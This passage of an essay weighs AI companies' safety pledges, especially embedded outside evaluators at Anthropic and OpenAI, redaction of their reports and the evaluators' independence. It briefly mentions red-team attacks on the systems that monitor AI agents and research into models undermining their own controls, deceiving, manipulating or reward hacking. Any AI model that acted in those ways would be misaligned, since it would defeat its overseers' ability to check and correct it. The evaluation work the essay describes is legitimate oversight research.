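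Apollo wanted to do this work, so it had an interest in making the argument. But two exercises listed on METR's website support it. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did much the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses that nobody could have found by testing a finished model from outside.

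METR's access to AI companies has grown. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. A few months later, four companies gave it their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could publish it.

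In September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA reported more of the terms in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). OpenAI announced its version a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

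| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | A topic agreed with each evaluator |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | On-site work within limits agreed beforehand |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |
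| Publication and delay | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them | The evaluators publish their findings, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Comment on the limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Ending | Anthropic could withdraw access | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots end after a fixed period unless the parties extend them |

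The four OpenAI evaluators don't all do the same job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. The team will examine training, tests and use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

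Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, in which the nonprofit has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly).

These are useful projects, but they aren't what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and praised the choice of evaluators, especially as nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

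The pilot may grow into what Altman promised, but so far OpenAI has started only a limited version of it.

On paper, Anthropic's arrangement gives deeper access, but it relies heavily on one evaluator. Anthropic says its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has four evaluators with different methods, so it matters less if one of them misses something. An ideal arrangement would combine Anthropic's level of access with OpenAI's variety of evaluators.

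### What redaction leaves

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, shows how much the detailed terms matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. That right was much broader than the one Anthropic had announced in October, which covered only narrow categories. The assessment may have come under separate terms, but someone who had read only the announcement would probably be surprised by what Anthropic could redact.

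METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is plausible, because every rival would want details of how to speed up AI research. But a company could also give this reason if the evidence were merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which is true. They do know that the evidence is missing, because METR had the right to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

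Even a heavily redacted review can correct a company's public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one example. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic thought it plausible that the figure was above 2, though its best estimate was just below. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

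Anthropic's public sentence was true, but many readers would have imagined a figure around 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which a reader of the public report alone could not have known.

### Can evaluators who need access stay independent?

A company may not give further access to an evaluator who writes a harsh report. This matters even if the company makes no threats, because the evaluator's managers can foresee the risk.

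The harshest critic of METR's role is Gyges (2026), whose *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* answers its own question with "No." Gyges makes four main objections:

- **Friendships.** METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff.
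- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- **Money.** METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies but does accept free use of their models, which is worth a lot. Gyges also traces $10 million of its funding, through a RAND programme, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- **Power.** A bank can't expel a government examiner, but Anthropic can expel METR.

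The objection about power is the most serious, even though Gyges ranks it last. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison fairly describes where METR's staff sit but exaggerates what they can do, because bank examiners have legal authority and METR can only publish its findings or leave.

The objection about money is weaker. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the RAND money for METR. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably keep operating if it lost one company's cooperation. It could also hire more people, though not nearly enough to watch everything Anthropic does.

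Friendships are a real conflict of interest, but METR hasn't behaved like a captured evaluator so far. It published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, corrected the company's description of its own speed-up and told readers that most of the best evidence was missing. The last two happened after Gyges wrote. But none of the three threatened a major launch, and nobody knows how METR would behave if it had to report something that would.

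Transluce discloses more about its funding than most evaluators do. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%. It received no money from the companies themselves, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a company from evaluating that company's models.

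The donations came with no conditions, so they give neither company direct control. But much of the donors' wealth is presumably in their employers' shares, so a report that cut Anthropic's value by a third might also reduce next year's gifts to Transluce. Transluce disclosed the donations, so readers can take this into account. The problem is somewhat less worrying for OpenAI's pilot, because Transluce depends much less on OpenAI's employees than on Anthropic's.

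Repeatable tests would also help, because an evaluator friendly to the company has less room to go easy on it if a second evaluator can rerun the tests. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside access and expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Requiring companies to give outside evaluators access would do more than relying on voluntary access. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI supports it, as Rubio-Licht reported. A company that planned to remove its evaluators after the first bad report would have little reason to back such a law. But the law would guarantee only that a report is written if companies could still release models that failed the assessment.

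### The tests applied

The table applies the six tests to METR's access at Anthropic and to a general pledge, Google DeepMind's mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

| Test | METR's access at Anthropic | Google DeepMind's mission |
|---|---|---|
| Could it be shown false? | Mostly. METR could report that staff withheld information, though "employee-like" leaves room for argument | Hardly. Nearly every product benefits somebody, and the company decides what "responsibly" means |
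| Who checks it? | METR, though the public can't see what Anthropic redacts | Nobody in particular |
| What does it cost? | Staff time, a risk of leaks and some embarrassment, with higher costs for a company that has more to hide | Nothing to say, and whatever the company chooses to spend on it |
| What follows a breach? | METR can complain in public or leave | Bad publicity, if anyone can show a breach |
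| How easily can the company change it? | Easily, but METR would notice and could tell people | Very easily |
| Does it match what the company says elsewhere? | Mostly. Amodei wants every leading company to do the same, but the terms of the November assessment were broader than the announcement suggested | Yes, because it is too vague to conflict with much |

METR's access does reasonably well on the first three tests and badly on the fourth and fifth. Anthropic could improve both with little effort. It could commit to keeping evaluators for, say, three years, and to publishing its reasons within a week if it ended the arrangement early. It could also include that promise in its regular reports to investors, so that a false statement would carry some legal risk.

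The mission statement fails nearly all the tests, but that doesn't make it dishonest. Mission statements describe a purpose and aren't evidence of much else. Google's promise to the White House to report on every significant new model does far better, because outsiders could see when a report was late.

Google's mission also shows a weakness in the sixth test. A vague statement passes automatically, and a company that makes precise statements to several audiences will eventually contradict itself and fail. Consistency therefore counts as evidence only if the statement also passed the first test.

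### How the tests can fail

Companies can learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Suppose Pellam promises to publish a safety newsletter on the first Monday of every month and to pay a charity $20 million if it misses one. Anyone can check whether Pellam keeps this promise, and breaking it would be expensive, but the newsletter won't stop a dangerous release. For any promise, it is worth asking how much safer people would be if the company kept it.

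The tests also can't show that a careful company is right. A company could publish precise limits, give evaluators access and give up large profits, and still release a dangerous model because everyone involved misunderstood it. This is a real possibility when the science is as unsettled as Cotra describes.

Wealth distorts the third test. A $20 million sacrifice could ruin a small company but would hardly affect Anthropic, so it makes sense to compare a cost with what the company can afford and what it gets in return. A small company may also fail the second test simply because nobody has time to evaluate it.

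A careful company that keeps its work secret is the hardest to judge. It may have good reasons. Delaney and colleagues point out that research on resisting attacks can help attackers, that some safety techniques also make models more capable, and that rivals or foreign governments could use them. Sometimes staff don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. Outside evaluators can be a security risk too. Attackers stole an access key from METR in 2026, although the key worked only for public models and METR believes no sensitive information leaked.

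In the signalling model, a careful company will still refuse an evaluator if the drawbacks of letting one in outweigh the benefit of being believed. From outside, it then looks much like a careless company with something to hide.

Silence should therefore count against a company less than openness counts in its favour. Suppose 30% of careful companies would admit an evaluator on good terms, but only 10% of careless ones would. If you start out 50% confident that a company is careful, learning that it has admitted an evaluator on those terms should raise your confidence to 75%, while learning that it has refused should lower it only to about 44%.

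A secretive company can still earn some trust by showing its work confidentially to a regulator, or to an evaluator who publishes only a conclusion and a description of what they were able to see. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its safety rules, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Once the company can safely release the rules, outsiders could confirm that it hadn't changed them since publishing the fingerprint. That wouldn't prove that anyone had followed the rules, but it would address the fifth test without revealing anything confidential.
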